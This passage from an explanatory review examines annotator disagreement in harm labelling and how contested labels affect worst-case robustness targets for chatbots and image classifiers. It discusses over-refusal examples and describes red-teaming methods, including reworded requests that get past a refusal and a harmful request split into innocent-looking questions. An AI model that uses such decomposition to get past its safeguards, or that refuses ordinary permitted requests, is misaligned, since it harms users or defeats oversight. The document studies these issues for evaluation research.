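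Systems predicted individuals' labels much better on some datasets than on others. On irony, which 506 people had labelled, the best system got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. Only the winning team did significantly better than that simple guess. On logical inference, where the same four people had labelled every item and explained their choices, the best system got 12.4% wrong, compared with 34.5% for the simple guess.

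The three best systems overall predicted individual annotators' labels, then combined them into soft labels. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-placed system, which gave a language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels. The winning team found that such examples helped greatly, while demographic details made almost no difference. Some smaller models did benefit from them.

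Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show whether a model can predict the views of people whose annotations it wasn't trained on. A deployed system would constantly have to do this.

### One rule or many opinions

Much of this dispute goes away once dataset builders decide what they want from annotators. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In prescriptive annotation, people set their own opinions aside and apply one written rule, while in descriptive annotation they give their own opinions, as in a survey. A company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive labels, whereas a researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive ones.

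To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators in the United Kingdom. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but with only a short definition. This experiment tested the effect of instructions directly, which the studies of chatbot safety did not do.

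| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

(Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two raters.) Pairs of annotators disagreed about three quarters less often with the detailed guidelines than with the short definition. That is a large effect, especially because an earlier panel had split two to one on every post. But the posts were hate speech data from Twitter, and guidelines for judging a chatbot's medical advice might work less well.

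Under a prescriptive rule, disagreement shows that somebody misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear, and the builders should find out which. In a descriptive project, disagreement is the finding, although errors can still occur. A low kappa there may just mean that people hold different views, so kappa can't serve as a measure of quality.

Aroyo and Welty would object that guidelines only "perfume" the agreement scores. In their example, a rule told annotators to treat geographic relations as static, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming somewhere to get away from the capital counted as placing her in the capital. Their objection is fair if the labels are supposed to show how people read the sentence, but weaker if they are supposed to show what a policy forbids. Even then, the kappa of 0.78 shows only that 20 people can apply somebody else's view of hate speech consistently,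 not that their own views were errors.

Even the form of the question affects people's answers. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues describe a study by Balagopalan and colleagues in which people judged, for instance, whether an outfit broke a dress code. Participants were less willing to say that something broke a rule than to say that it had the features the rule banned. Building harm labels from a checklist, as in DICES, may therefore flag more outputs than asking directly whether they are harmful.

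### Why harm datasets are often unclear

Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 English-language datasets of hate speech and other abuse. They judged five to be clearly descriptive or clearly prescriptive, four to lean one way, and two to fit neither type. One of those two gave annotators 11 specific criteria, which sounds prescriptive, but annotators had to use their own opinion to apply one of them, whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag. The other gave a brief definition of hate speech, much like the one that made no difference in the experiment.

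For practical reasons, dataset builders end up with labels that neither apply one standard consistently nor describe the range of opinion. A thorough rule is long (Facebook's leaked moderation guidelines ran to 300 pages), and crowd workers won't read it. Even a long rule leaves gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgement. The typical panel of three people per item is also far too small to serve as a survey. Taking a majority vote hides both problems.

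DICES is also hard to classify. Its diverse pool of raters suits a descriptive project, but its checklist looks prescriptive. The raters who objected when the chatbot changed the subject were either making a mistake or reporting an opinion, and we can't tell which from the design.

### When the majority is not the group affected

Individual labels let researchers check whose opinion the majority reflects. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* that members of a group are usually well placed to judge text that may demean it, because they would bear the harm and probably know most about it. But they are also likely to be outvoted. If a group makes up 10% of the rater pool, five randomly chosen raters will include nobody from it 59% of the time and a majority from it less than 1% of the time.

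Fleisig, Abebe and Klein built a system to find such cases. One part predicts which group a comment targets. Another predicts how offensive each rater will find the comment, from 0 to 4, using the text, the rater's demographics and their answers to a survey about online content. Adding the demographics and survey answers to the text reduced the average error for individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.69 points. For the average rating among members of the targeted group, the error fell from 0.76 to 0.59.

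The text-only version must predict the same rating for every rater of a comment, so some improvement over it was to be expected. The target groups the system predicted exactly matched the researchers' own list for only 58 of the 100 comments they checked. The figures measure how well the system predicts ratings, not how often a targeted group and the majority disagree.

Opinions also differ within groups. The most useful single fact for predicting a rater's judgments was whether they considered toxic comments a problem, slightly ahead of race. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein warn against treating a group as uniform, and suggest using the predictions to decide when to collect more labels or send a case to a human moderator. The approach suits insults better than content such as weapon instructions, which may have no identifiable target group to ask.

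### Objections to keeping every label

Careless people disagree with others too, so a dataset that keeps every label will keep some careless ones. Perspectivists accept this and look for ways to detect carelessness without penalizing dissent. One is to include a few items so clear that any attentive person would get them right. Aroyo and Welty set aside the most ambiguous sentences, then flag workers who often disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other worker. They report that their measures identify low-quality workers with more than 90% effectiveness. Raters D and E would probably pass this check because they agree with each other, but D would look careless if nobody else on the panel shared D's opinion.

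Asking annotators for reasons can help a lone dissenter. For VariErr, the inference dataset in the 2025 competition, four annotators explained their labels and later judged whether each label and explanation was valid, including their own. An annotator who rejects their own earlier label probably made a mistake the first time, while one who stands by it has at least given an explanation that others can assess. The process is labour-intensive, requiring 7,732 of these second judgements for 500 items.

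The objection that a few raters can't represent a group is harder to answer. Röttger and colleagues say that a representative spread of opinion on each item takes dozens of annotators, if not hundreds. One project they cite recruited 641 people but had them label only 15 texts. Models can fill gaps using information from similar raters, at the risk of attributing to people opinions they don't hold. However, a majority vote among three or five people doesn't represent the public either, and keeping each person's label at least shows how small the sample is.

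Critics also complain that perspectivists postpone a decision that somebody has to make, since a chatbot either answers a request or declines it. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues concede much of this, noting that models usually still give one output and that researchers have few ways to judge it other than comparing it with the majority label. Plank likewise found that most papers on learning from varied labels still test against hard labels, which give each item a single answer. But having to make a decision doesn't justify discarding the individual labels beforehand. If developers keep those labels, they can compare aggregation rules or explicitly choose the makeup of a panel, and others can see what the choice changed.

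Some views about harm may be mistaken. Perspectivists needn't deny this, and *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* states that even strong perspectivism allows for a ground truth in factual tasks. Judgements of harm mix facts with values, but the factual part can still be wrong. A rater who approves a poisonous home remedy because they believe it is safe has made an error, even if most of the panel agrees.

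New information sometimes shows that annotators were mistaken. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which annotators were less likely to call text in African American English offensive if they knew the dialect or the author's probable race. Presumably, some annotators without this information had misread the text, and a majority vote could easily have preserved their errors.

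Prejudice is a harder case, because a rater who considers any mention of a gay couple harmful may know all the facts and apply that standard consistently. A descriptive dataset should record the opinion, but recording it gives developers no reason to train a model to follow it. Röttger and colleagues write of "diverse valid beliefs" but offer no test of validity, and Cabitza and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) propose a partial solution in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. Their statistical framework separates sources of variation such as difficult items, biased annotators and momentary noise, and includes a diagnostic for whether a task is better described by one shared truth or by several individual ones. The diagnostic could show that raters consistently apply different standards, but not which standard a model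 should meet.

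## Is a worst-case target well defined when harm is contested?

A worst-case target is well defined once somebody chooses a criterion for harm. When reasonable people apply different criteria, there are several worst-case targets, and a model can meet one while missing another. Average-case targets have the same problem, but contested outputs affect an average only in proportion to how often they occur. In the worst case, even rare contested outputs matter because an adversary can seek them out.

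### Three definitions of failure

Diochnos and colleagues sorted earlier work on classifiers by what researchers counted as a successful attack. In each case, an adversary changes an input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$. The model's answer is $h$ and the correct answer is $c$.

| Definition | The attack succeeds if | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error region | $h(x') \neq c(x')$ | The model is wrong about the changed input |
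| Prediction change | $h(x') \neq h(x)$ | The model changes its answer |
| Corrupted instance | $h(x') \neq c(x)$ | The answer doesn't match the original input's label |

The three definitions coincide if the model was right about the original input and small changes never alter the correct answer. Cat photographs with slightly altered pixels usually meet both conditions. But if the adversary may change the image so much that the cat becomes a dog, a perfect classifier will answer "dog". The error-region definition accepts this answer, while the other two count it as a failure even though it is correct. Diochnos and colleagues use the error-region definition by default, under which a perfect classifier always has zero risk. The robust risk of Mądry and colleagues keeps the original label whatever the adversary does, so it is a corrupted-instance definition and makes sense only for changes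 too small to change the correct label.

The choice can matter a great deal. A model might output "yes" only if an input has all of 100 features, although the correct rule requires just 3 of them. If each feature is present or absent at random, the paper's formulas imply that an adversary must alter 50 features on average to change the model's answer, which makes the model look very robust. But the adversary needs at most 4 changes to make the answer wrong. Switching on the three features that matter is usually enough, because the correct answer becomes "yes" while the model still outputs "no".

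Diochnos and colleagues write only about classifiers, so applying their definitions to chatbots is an extrapolation. Suppose a model refuses a plain request for fake news, but the tester rewords the request and gets the headline about the pizza-powered Tesla. The model fails under the prediction-change definition because it switched from refusing to answering. It also fails under the corrupted-instance definition because it answered a request that the tester had listed as one to refuse. Under the error-region definition, it fails only if the headline really is harmful.

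The first two verdicts are convenient because nobody has to read the headline. Rando and colleagues point out that many automated judges take the same shortcut and count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, most studies of such attacks define safety as refusing harmful requests, an assumption that researchers increasingly question. Practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) were unsure whether a model fails as soon as it engages with a harmful request or only if it gives accurate, usable information.

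The error-region definition is the right one for preventing harm, but it requires a correct label for every output an adversary could obtain.

### Where the correct label could come from

Image researchers faced a milder version of this problem when they dropped the limit on how far an adversary may change a picture. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which classifiers had to tell birds from bicycles and attackers could submit any image. A submitted image had no earlier labelled version to take its label from, so people had to label each one. A single successful attack was enough to break a defence, but an attack succeeded only if every human judge agreed that the picture was obviously a bird, for example, and the classifier confidently called it a bicycle.

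Classifiers could also abstain, even on every attack, but they had to get 80% of a set of ordinary images right, so one that always abstained would not qualify. Brown and colleagues add in a footnote that avoiding all confident mistakes may be possible only for unambiguous tasks.

Their target is well defined because it leaves out every image the judges disagree about. This matters little for birds and bicycles, since few people care how a model classifies a picture that could be either. It matters more for harm, because a test that counted only unanimous verdicts would leave out the pizza headline, and also a reply that 90% of people found dangerous.

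A law or company policy can supply labels even when people disagree, with an expert deciding difficult cases. But the rule must be sensible as well as precise. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that labels a response undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Every possible output then has a definite label, so worst-case robustness is well defined, but it is useless because the rule is arbitrary.

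Real policies are better than that, but they differ between developers. Schwinn and colleagues observe that developers align their models to different objectives, so it is hard for a benchmark to measure the same property in each. Some benchmarks treat copyright compliance as a security property. A model whose developer never tried to stop it from reciting song lyrics could score badly on such a benchmark while behaving as intended. A policy therefore gives a company a usable target for its own product but doesn't settle how to compare products built to different policies.

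### Counting the people who object

If no single policy governs the case, we can replace the one correct label with $p(y)$, the share of people in a stated population who call output $y$ harmful. This is a soft label for the whole population instead of a small panel. An output counts as a failure if $p(y)$ reaches a threshold $t$. None of the papers above defines robustness this way, but we use this definition here because it makes the effect of disagreement easy to see.

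Putting this threshold test in place of the judge's verdict in the earlier formula for language models, with $q$ for a prompt, gives the failure rate

$$\rho(t) = \mathbb{E}_{g\sim G}\left[\,\max_{q \in P} \mathbf{1}\{\,p(f(q)) \geq t\,\}\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For each goal, only the most widely condemned output that the attacker can obtain matters. The failure rate is the share of goals for which at least a fraction $t$ of people condemn that output.

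Once somebody has chosen a population and a threshold, this rate has exactly one value. The familiar aggregation rules are special cases. Majority vote sets the threshold just above 0.5, unanimity sets it at 1, and any-objection sets it just above 0.

An evaluator attacks two hypothetical models with the same 100 requests and keeps each model's worst output for each request. Model A gives 10 outputs that 95% of people call harmful. Model B gives 2 outputs that 95% of people call harmful and 30 that 40% call harmful. Nobody calls the remaining outputs harmful.

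| Threshold | Model A's failure rate | Model B's failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 10% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Model B is five times as robust as A at a threshold of 0.5 and less than a third as robust at 0.3. If failures require unanimity, both models are perfect, although A gives ten outputs that nearly everyone condemns. The models, the attacks and the people's opinions are the same in every row. (Whether changing the evaluator reverses the ranking of real models is a separate, empirical question.)

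Choosing a threshold makes the target well defined, but testers can still measure it badly if they ask too few people. Suppose they settle on majority vote but ask only five people about each output. At least three of the five will object to an output with $p = 0.4$ about 32% of the time. On average, Model B's measured failure rate would then be about 11.5%, slightly worse than A's 10%, even though B's true rate under majority vote is 2%.

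The threshold also matters more for worst-case scores than for averages. A third model might give an output with $p = 0.4$ once in every 100 attempts at each goal and be otherwise harmless. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would raise its average failure rate from 0% to 1%. Against the attacker with 392 tries in the earlier example, the same change would raise its failure rate from 0% to 98%.

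### Rankings that hold at every threshold

Some comparisons don't depend on the threshold. These can be identified by ranking each model's 100 worst outputs from most to least condemned and comparing the two lists rank by rank. If the first model's output never has a higher $p$ than the second's at the same rank, the first model is at least as robust at every threshold. Economists call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. If the first model's output has a higher $p$ at even one rank, that model does worse at some threshold.

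Suppose Model C gives 5 outputs with $p = 0.95$ and 5 with $p = 0.4$. C is at least as robust as A at every threshold, because its first five outputs match A's and its next five are less widely condemned than A's. The comparison between C and B still depends on the threshold. C fails on fewer requests than B at 0.3 (10% versus 32%) but on more at 0.5 (5% versus 2%).

A ranking that holds at every threshold also holds for any score that adds up penalties, as long as an output's penalty never falls when more people object to it. The simplest such score is the average of $p$ over all 100 requests, which is 0.095 for A and 0.139 for B. This average ranks even A and B without requiring a single threshold, but it gives every threshold equal weight, so one person's objection counts the same whether it is the first or the ninetieth. Someone who thinks near-universal condemnation is much worse than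 a split could reasonably reject that weighting and prefer B.

The value of $p$ also depends on who the raters are. The DICES reply about the lynching tree, for instance, has a $p$ above 0.5 among Black raters and below 0.5 among White raters. A ranking can hold at every threshold for one group and fail for another, so a claim that one model is safer "for everyone" would have to pass the line-up test in each group separately.

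### Targets that no model can meet

Any model that passes at a low threshold also passes at every higher one, so a model that never drew an objection from anybody would be robust by everyone's standard. A cautious developer might therefore use the lowest possible threshold to avoid having to choose one, but this is difficult because people can object to refusals too.

For a given request, let $v$ be the smallest share of objectors that any response could achieve, including a refusal:

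$$v = \min_y p(y).$$

If $v$ is at or above the threshold, every model fails on that request by definition, even without an attacker and however well its developers trained it.

Take the PluriHarms question about self-harm in the academic literature, which a nurse or a person in danger might ask. Suppose that people react to the three best available responses as follows (the figures are invented):

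| Response | Share who call it harmful |
| --- | --- |
| A direct answer | 45% |
| General information and a helpline number | 6% |
| A refusal | 15% |

At a threshold of 10%, the model can pass by giving general information and the helpline number. At 5%, no response would pass, so a failure is evidence about the request and the people judging it, but not about the model.

How often this happens depends on how many people regard withholding help as harmful. The DICES raters who objected when the chatbot changed the subject were objecting to something close to a refusal. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, warn about exaggerated refusals and cite a model that wouldn't give information on buying a can of Coke. Most people would probably call that refusal useless rather than harmful. Refusing to help someone in danger is a stronger case, but neither source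 measures how many people would consider it harmful.

Developers can avoid this problem by scoring harm and usefulness separately. The bird-or-bicycle contest did this by never counting abstentions as mistakes and using a separate accuracy requirement to rule out abstaining on everything. Rando and colleagues note that a model can be trivially safe by refusing all requests, so testers must also measure how useful it is. If a refusal can never count as harmful, $v$ is always zero and a perfect safety score is always possible. But this approach defines harm to exclude refusals, and people who object to refusals dispute that definition.

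An any-objection rule would be impractical even if nobody minded refusals. Suppose each of 104 raters has a 2% chance of flagging a harmless reply by accident. The chance that nobody flags it is $0.98^{104}$, or about 12%. The more people the testers ask, the less robust the model looks. A threshold of a few percent avoids most of this, provided that enough people rate each output. (Ambiguous labels may also limit how robust a trained model can be on requests that do have an acceptable response, which is a different problem.)

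### Harms that people agree about

The threshold would hardly matter if nearly every output had a $p$ close to 0 or 1, because all but the most extreme thresholds would then give about the same failure rate. Someone who mainly worries about severe harms could therefore accept everything above but reply that it doesn't affect those cases. PluriHarms offers some support for this reply, since its raters gave the plainly harmful requests very high scores.

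Feffer and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call a risk "dissentive" if people may disagree about its definition or how threatening it is, and "consentive" if people agree on both, so that a properly working system should not produce the content in any context. Their examples of dissentive risk include hate speech, bloody images and instructions for building a bomb. Their consentive examples are leaks of private information or training data, insecure code and phishing material.

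A survey of 104 papers on red teaming and related attacks found that 69 dealt only with dissentive risks, 19 only with consentive risks, 14 with both and 2 with neither. The survey concludes that researchers have put too much effort into preventing outputs that are acceptable in some contexts. Work on dissentive risks also relies on somebody's values, whether or not the paper states them. For instance, one benchmark in the survey measures alignment with Chinese values, while other evaluations may reflect the values of the English-speaking world.

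The distinction is useful, but Feffer and colleagues sorted the risks themselves, without asking people whether they agreed, and some of the consentive examples look contestable. Companies send staff mock phishing emails as training, and computer security teachers need insecure code to show their students. Conversely, the bomb question is an odd example of dissent, at least if the person asking has named a target. Feffer and colleagues do say that the two types are ends of a spectrum, but to place a risk on it, researchers would have to measure something like $p$ for actual outputs.

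Rando and colleagues discuss a related argument, that preventing harmful outputs may be easier than making image classifiers robust, because a classifier has to give the right answer in each context, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, such as instructions for making explosives, in every context. They reply that somebody can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and combine the answers. This is a problem for $p$ too. People may agree that the complete instructions are harmful and also agree that each separate answer is fine, in which case counting objections to single outputs reveals no failure. The judges would have to see everything the attacker collected, so even when people agree about a harm, someone still has to decide whether to judge outputs singly or together.

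### A deliberately narrow target

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to build a system with an extremely low failure rate, and they chose a harm to suit that goal. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and a classifier had to block any new sentence that introduced an injury to a character. A fictional injury hurts nobody, but a large team of non-experts could recognise one fairly easily.

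The definition was still quite detailed. On the most natural reading, the new sentence had to introduce an injury to a living person or animal, or show that an injury already mentioned was worse than the reader would expect. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or cut and have begun by the end of the sentence. Illness and death counted. The labellers also received a document with examples and rulings on edge cases.

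Labellers could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and Ziegler and colleagues treated "unsure" as an injury when training the classifier. If labellers were tied and no staff member had labelled the text, the researchers used the most injurious label. This amounts to a low threshold, and the classifiers blocked about a quarter of the harmless sentences in a random sample. Raters still judged the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones. When the classifier blocked a sentence, the language model could propose another. A chatbot that declines a medical question usually has no equally good substitute to offer, and Ziegler and colleagues say their result needs testing on more open-ended tasks.

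Even with this narrow target, labellers disagreed more often about adversarial snippets. Two people labelled every item in the test data. They disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary story snippets and 10.2% of adversarial ones, which contractors had written to get past the classifier. Part of the increase is due to the mix of snippets. Only 2.4% of the ordinary ones contained an injury, compared with 84% of the adversarial test set, and it is easy to agree about a story in which nothing violent happens. The figures therefore don't show that the injuries in adversarial snippets were harder to judge.

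There is other evidence that it was, though. Ziegler and colleagues report that the contractors tended to write borderline examples, particularly against the more robust classifiers. In one, a character promises to send a message about the weather if he manages to wound somebody, and the new sentence is a text message predicting snow. The task encouraged such examples because the contractors had to lower the classifier's score while keeping an injury in the text, which is probably easiest in borderline cases. We can infer that as a model gets better at avoiding clear failures, a larger share of the failures that attackers find will tend to be contested. The same inference would apply to chatbots.

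The test data had no "unsure" option because of a miscommunication with the company that supplied the labellers. Without it, the labellers answered "yes" to many borderline adversarial examples, so some of the recorded failures might otherwise have been labelled "unsure".

The criterion also affected the results on ordinary snippets. Each of the four classifiers missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious ones, and together they missed only four different snippets. Ziegler and colleagues considered only one of those four clearly injurious. In another, somebody tells a character called Logan that he didn't look so good last time, which could mean that he had been hurt or drunk.

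| Classifier | All misses | Clear misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adversarial training | 2 | 1 |
| With manual attacks | 3 | 1 |
| With paraphrased attacks added | 2 | 1 |
| With tool-assisted attacks added | 2 | 0 |

The last column is a recount using the researchers' comments on each snippet. These numbers are far too small to rank the classifiers, but they show that when failures are very rare, a few borderline cases can make up most of the count.

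At least one failure can't be attributed to disagreement about borderline injuries. After about an hour of trying, one researcher got a sentence accepted in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly. A narrow definition is valuable partly because it lets testers find such failures without first settling what counts as harm in general. For much the same reason, Rando and colleagues recommend formal, well-defined problems when the aim is scientific understanding. They add that showing that real systems can produce harmful content is still worthwhile if the danger is clear and immediate, even when nobody can say precisely how harmful the content is.

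### Contested words and vague words

Two ideas from philosophy help show which disputes a better definition could end. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that people can disagree endlessly about the proper use of words like "art" and "democracy", with respectable arguments on every side. His main example is an imaginary bowling championship without a scoring system. One team specialises in speed, another in direction and another in spin. Each team's supporters call it the champion because they think it plays best, and no rule could prove them wrong.

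For Gallie, people use an essentially contested concept to praise an achievement with several parts. They can rank those parts differently in importance, and new circumstances can change what counts as the achievement. Each side knows that others use different criteria, and all sides should be able to trace their views to a shared example of how the thing is done. Calling an AI system "safe" meets most of these conditions. It is praise, and it combines how bad an outcome would be, how likely it is and who would suffer. But raters in a labelling project seldom know one another's criteria, and they have no agreed example of a safe chatbot.

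Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, applies Gallie's idea to medical education, where people argue about "competence" and "professionalism". If Gallie is right, sharper definitions or better data won't end such arguments, though we tend to assume they will. A sharper definition of "safe" would let testers measure something, but people who rank the parts of safety differently would still dispute whether it was the right thing to measure.

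Gallie also considers the objection that some long disputes persist only because one word covers two concepts, and that they end when people separate them. This objection is more useful here than his theory. The argument about the pizza headline may be one of these disputes, because one reader is asking about the model's safety training and the other about the effect on the public. Their answers are compatible, and testers could report both. But separating questions won't help two people who agree on what a reply would probably lead to and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

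Vagueness is a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry distinguishes borderline cases that further inquiry could settle from those that nothing could settle. Whether a boy is obese may be unclear at a glance, but weighing and measuring him settles it. No further inquiry would settle whether cutting one head off a two-headed man counts as decapitating him. Contested outputs include both kinds. An expert can find out whether a home remedy is poisonous, but not the exact point at which a tasteless joke becomes harmful.

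Supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness, offers a careful way to describe the unclear cases. Its best-known statement is Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). In this theory, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its terms precise, false if it is false on every one, and neither otherwise.

The theory gives sensible results for the invented models when every threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 is accepted as a way of making "harmful" precise. Model A fails on exactly 10% of requests. Model B definitely fails on 2%, and for another 30% there is no fact about whether it fails, so an honest report would give its failure rate as 2% to 32%. "C is at least as robust as A" is true, while "B is more robust than A" is neither true nor false. Oddly, "either A or B is more robust than the other" is true because it holds at every accepted threshold, even though nothing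 settles which one it is.

The theory leaves open which thresholds or standards are acceptable, and that choice determines which outputs are definitely harmful. If each person's own standard is acceptable, an output is definitely harmful only when everyone condemns it. Model A then has no definite failures, because 5% of people see nothing wrong with its worst outputs. Excluding the standards of the careless and the prejudiced would help, but the border between acceptable and unacceptable standards is also unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about twilight, which lies between day and night but has no sharp beginning itself.

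Its entry also suggests how to judge a proposed cut-off when none can be the true one. A good cut-off is simple, leaves the classification of most clear cases unchanged and proves fruitful. The rule that an injury must be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut meets this standard well. Labellers could apply it, it covers nearly everything people ordinarily call an injury, and it allowed Ziegler and colleagues to count failures on 100,033 snippets. The hibiscus rule is even simpler, but it misclassifies almost every clear case of harm.

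## Does label ambiguity limit how robust a model can be?

A cut-off gives every borderline case a label, but it doesn't make those cases easier to classify. If people can barely tell which label an item deserves, a model will probably mislabel it sometimes, and an attacker can search for such items. Some failures in a robustness test may therefore come from ambiguous items rather than a weakness in the model.

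The best evidence is about image classifiers, which are much less accurate when an attacker may alter the images slightly. On CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that Mądry and colleagues used, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best ordinary classifier is right 99.5% of the time. The best robust accuracy, meaning the share of images a model still gets right under attack, is 73.71% on RobustBench, the standard leaderboard. That result allows the attacker to shift each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

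### Fifty opinions on each image

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) measured how ambiguous these photographs are by asking people to sort the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into the dataset's ten categories, such as cat, dog, ship and truck. Each of 2,571 participants classified 200 images. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials, and the researchers dropped 14 participants who often misclassified the obvious images. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgements, or about 51 per image. The researchers built it mainly to train classifiers on soft labels.

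Peterson and colleagues chose these photographs partly because they measure only 32 by 32 pixels. People mislabel sharp pictures of distinct categories so rarely that a few dozen answers per picture would reveal little.

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, turned these votes into a score for each image. If $c$ is the image's assigned label and $\eta_k$ is the share of people who chose label $k$, the label uncertainty is

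$$\mathrm{LU} = 1 - \eta_c + \max_{k \neq c} \eta_k.$$

Suppose 50 people label each of two images. The first is assigned the label "horse", and 49 people agree while one says "deer". Its score is 1 − 0.98 + 0.02 = 0.04. The second is assigned the label "cat", but only 23 people agree, while 21 say "dog" and 6 say "deer". Its score is 1 − 0.46 + 0.42 = 0.96. A score of 1 means that another label is as popular as the assigned one. A score near 2 means that nearly everyone chose the same other label, so the assigned label is probably a mistake.

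More than 80% of the images score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7. Zhang and Evans found that the images the leaderboard's robust models misclassify have an average score between 0.17 and 0.23, depending on the model, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set.

Ambiguous images are therefore overrepresented among the errors, but an average of about 0.2 is still low. If every image scored either 0 or 1, that average would mean four in five errors were on images that nobody found ambiguous.

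### How high could robust accuracy go?

Errors on unaltered images limit robustness, because an attacker can also succeed on any image that lies close enough to one of them. Robust accuracy is then 100% minus the share of images that are errors or lie close to one. To find the highest robust accuracy possible, Zhang and Evans searched for the set of errors with the fewest images near it:

$$\text{ceiling} = 1 - \min_{E}\, \mu(E_\varepsilon) \quad \text{subject to } \mu(E) \geq \alpha \text{ and } \mathrm{LU}(E) \geq \gamma.$$

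Here $E$ is the set of images the model misclassifies, $\mu$ measures the share of all images that are in a set, and $E_\varepsilon$ is $E$ plus every image that a permitted change could move into $E$. The model's clean error, its error rate without an attack, is at least $\alpha$, and the average label uncertainty of the images in $E$ is at least $\gamma$.

Earlier researchers had left out the condition on label uncertainty, so their search could place errors wherever they did the least damage, even among images that any sensible classifier would get right. Zhang and Evans prove this for a simple case with two classes, each a round cloud of points. Errors do the least damage at the far outer edge of one cloud, but real classifiers mostly make mistakes near the boundary between the clouds. Zhang and Evans therefore set $\gamma$ to 0.17, about the level they had measured in real models.

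For models with a clean error of at least 8%, the estimated ceiling on robustness was about 82%, compared with 90% when the search ignored labels. The best model at the time, with a clean error of about 8%, reached 66%, which is 34 points short of 100% and about 16 points below the estimated ceiling.

| Source of the shortfall | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Errors on unaltered images | 8 |
| Images that lie close to errors, ignoring labels | 2 |
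| Extra loss because real errors are on ambiguous images | 8 |
| Gap between the ceiling and the best model | 16 |

By this estimate, ambiguity explains about a quarter of the shortfall, and nearly half remains unexplained. Zhang and Evans conclude that images with uncertain labels may be a more fundamental cause of vulnerability than the closeness of images to each other.

That conclusion depends on the 8% clean error. In an appendix, they repeat the estimate for a clean error of 5% and get a ceiling of about 91%, compared with about 92% when the search ignores labels. The 1.4-point difference is barely larger than the variation between repeated runs and smaller than the loss of about 3 points from closeness. The leaderboard's best model now has a clean error of 6.3%, so the 82% ceiling does not apply to it. Its ceiling is presumably between 82% and 91%.

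These ceilings are also estimates, not proven limits. The search adds one block of errors at a time, always choosing the best next block, so it can miss a better overall arrangement. A more thorough search of the same images could raise the ceilings but not lower them.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, derive a different ceiling from uncertain labels. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when the same image can belong to more than one class, such as a photograph that seems to show a cat but could show a dog from behind. Requiring robustness raises this error, because a robust classifier must give the same answer for an image and everything near it, which blends the labels of neighbouring images. They estimate that certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49%. Certified accuracy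 counts an image only if a mathematical proof covers every permitted change, so this figure isn't comparable with the leaderboard's 73.71%. The best certified result they report, from 2023, is 62.84%, which is much closer to its ceiling.

### Abstaining on ambiguous images

If ambiguous images cause failures, a model should do better when it can decline to classify them. Zhang and Evans tested this on a robust classifier from 2019 by removing the 2% of images with label uncertainty above 0.7. Robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. The most it could have reached was 60.7%, if the classifier had failed on every removed image.

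The classifier withstood attack on 5,950 of the original 10,000 images and on about 5,920 of the 9,800 that remained after the ambiguous ones were removed. It had therefore failed on roughly 170 of the 200 removed images, or 85%, compared with 40% of all images. Ambiguous images are much easier to attack, but there are so few of them that they account for only about 4% of the classifier's 4,050 failures.

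Abstaining would also be harder in practice. The experiment used the votes of about 50 people to decide which images to skip, whereas a deployed system would have to estimate the ambiguity of each new image. When Zhang and Evans tried to identify ambiguous images from a classifier's predicted probabilities, the results matched people's uncertainty only weakly.

### Changes that alter the right answer

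The ambiguity so far was in the original photographs, but an attack can also change what an image shows. Most tests don't check for this because they keep the original label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies changes that alter the label people give but not the model's prediction. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but a robust model still classifies it as a 3.

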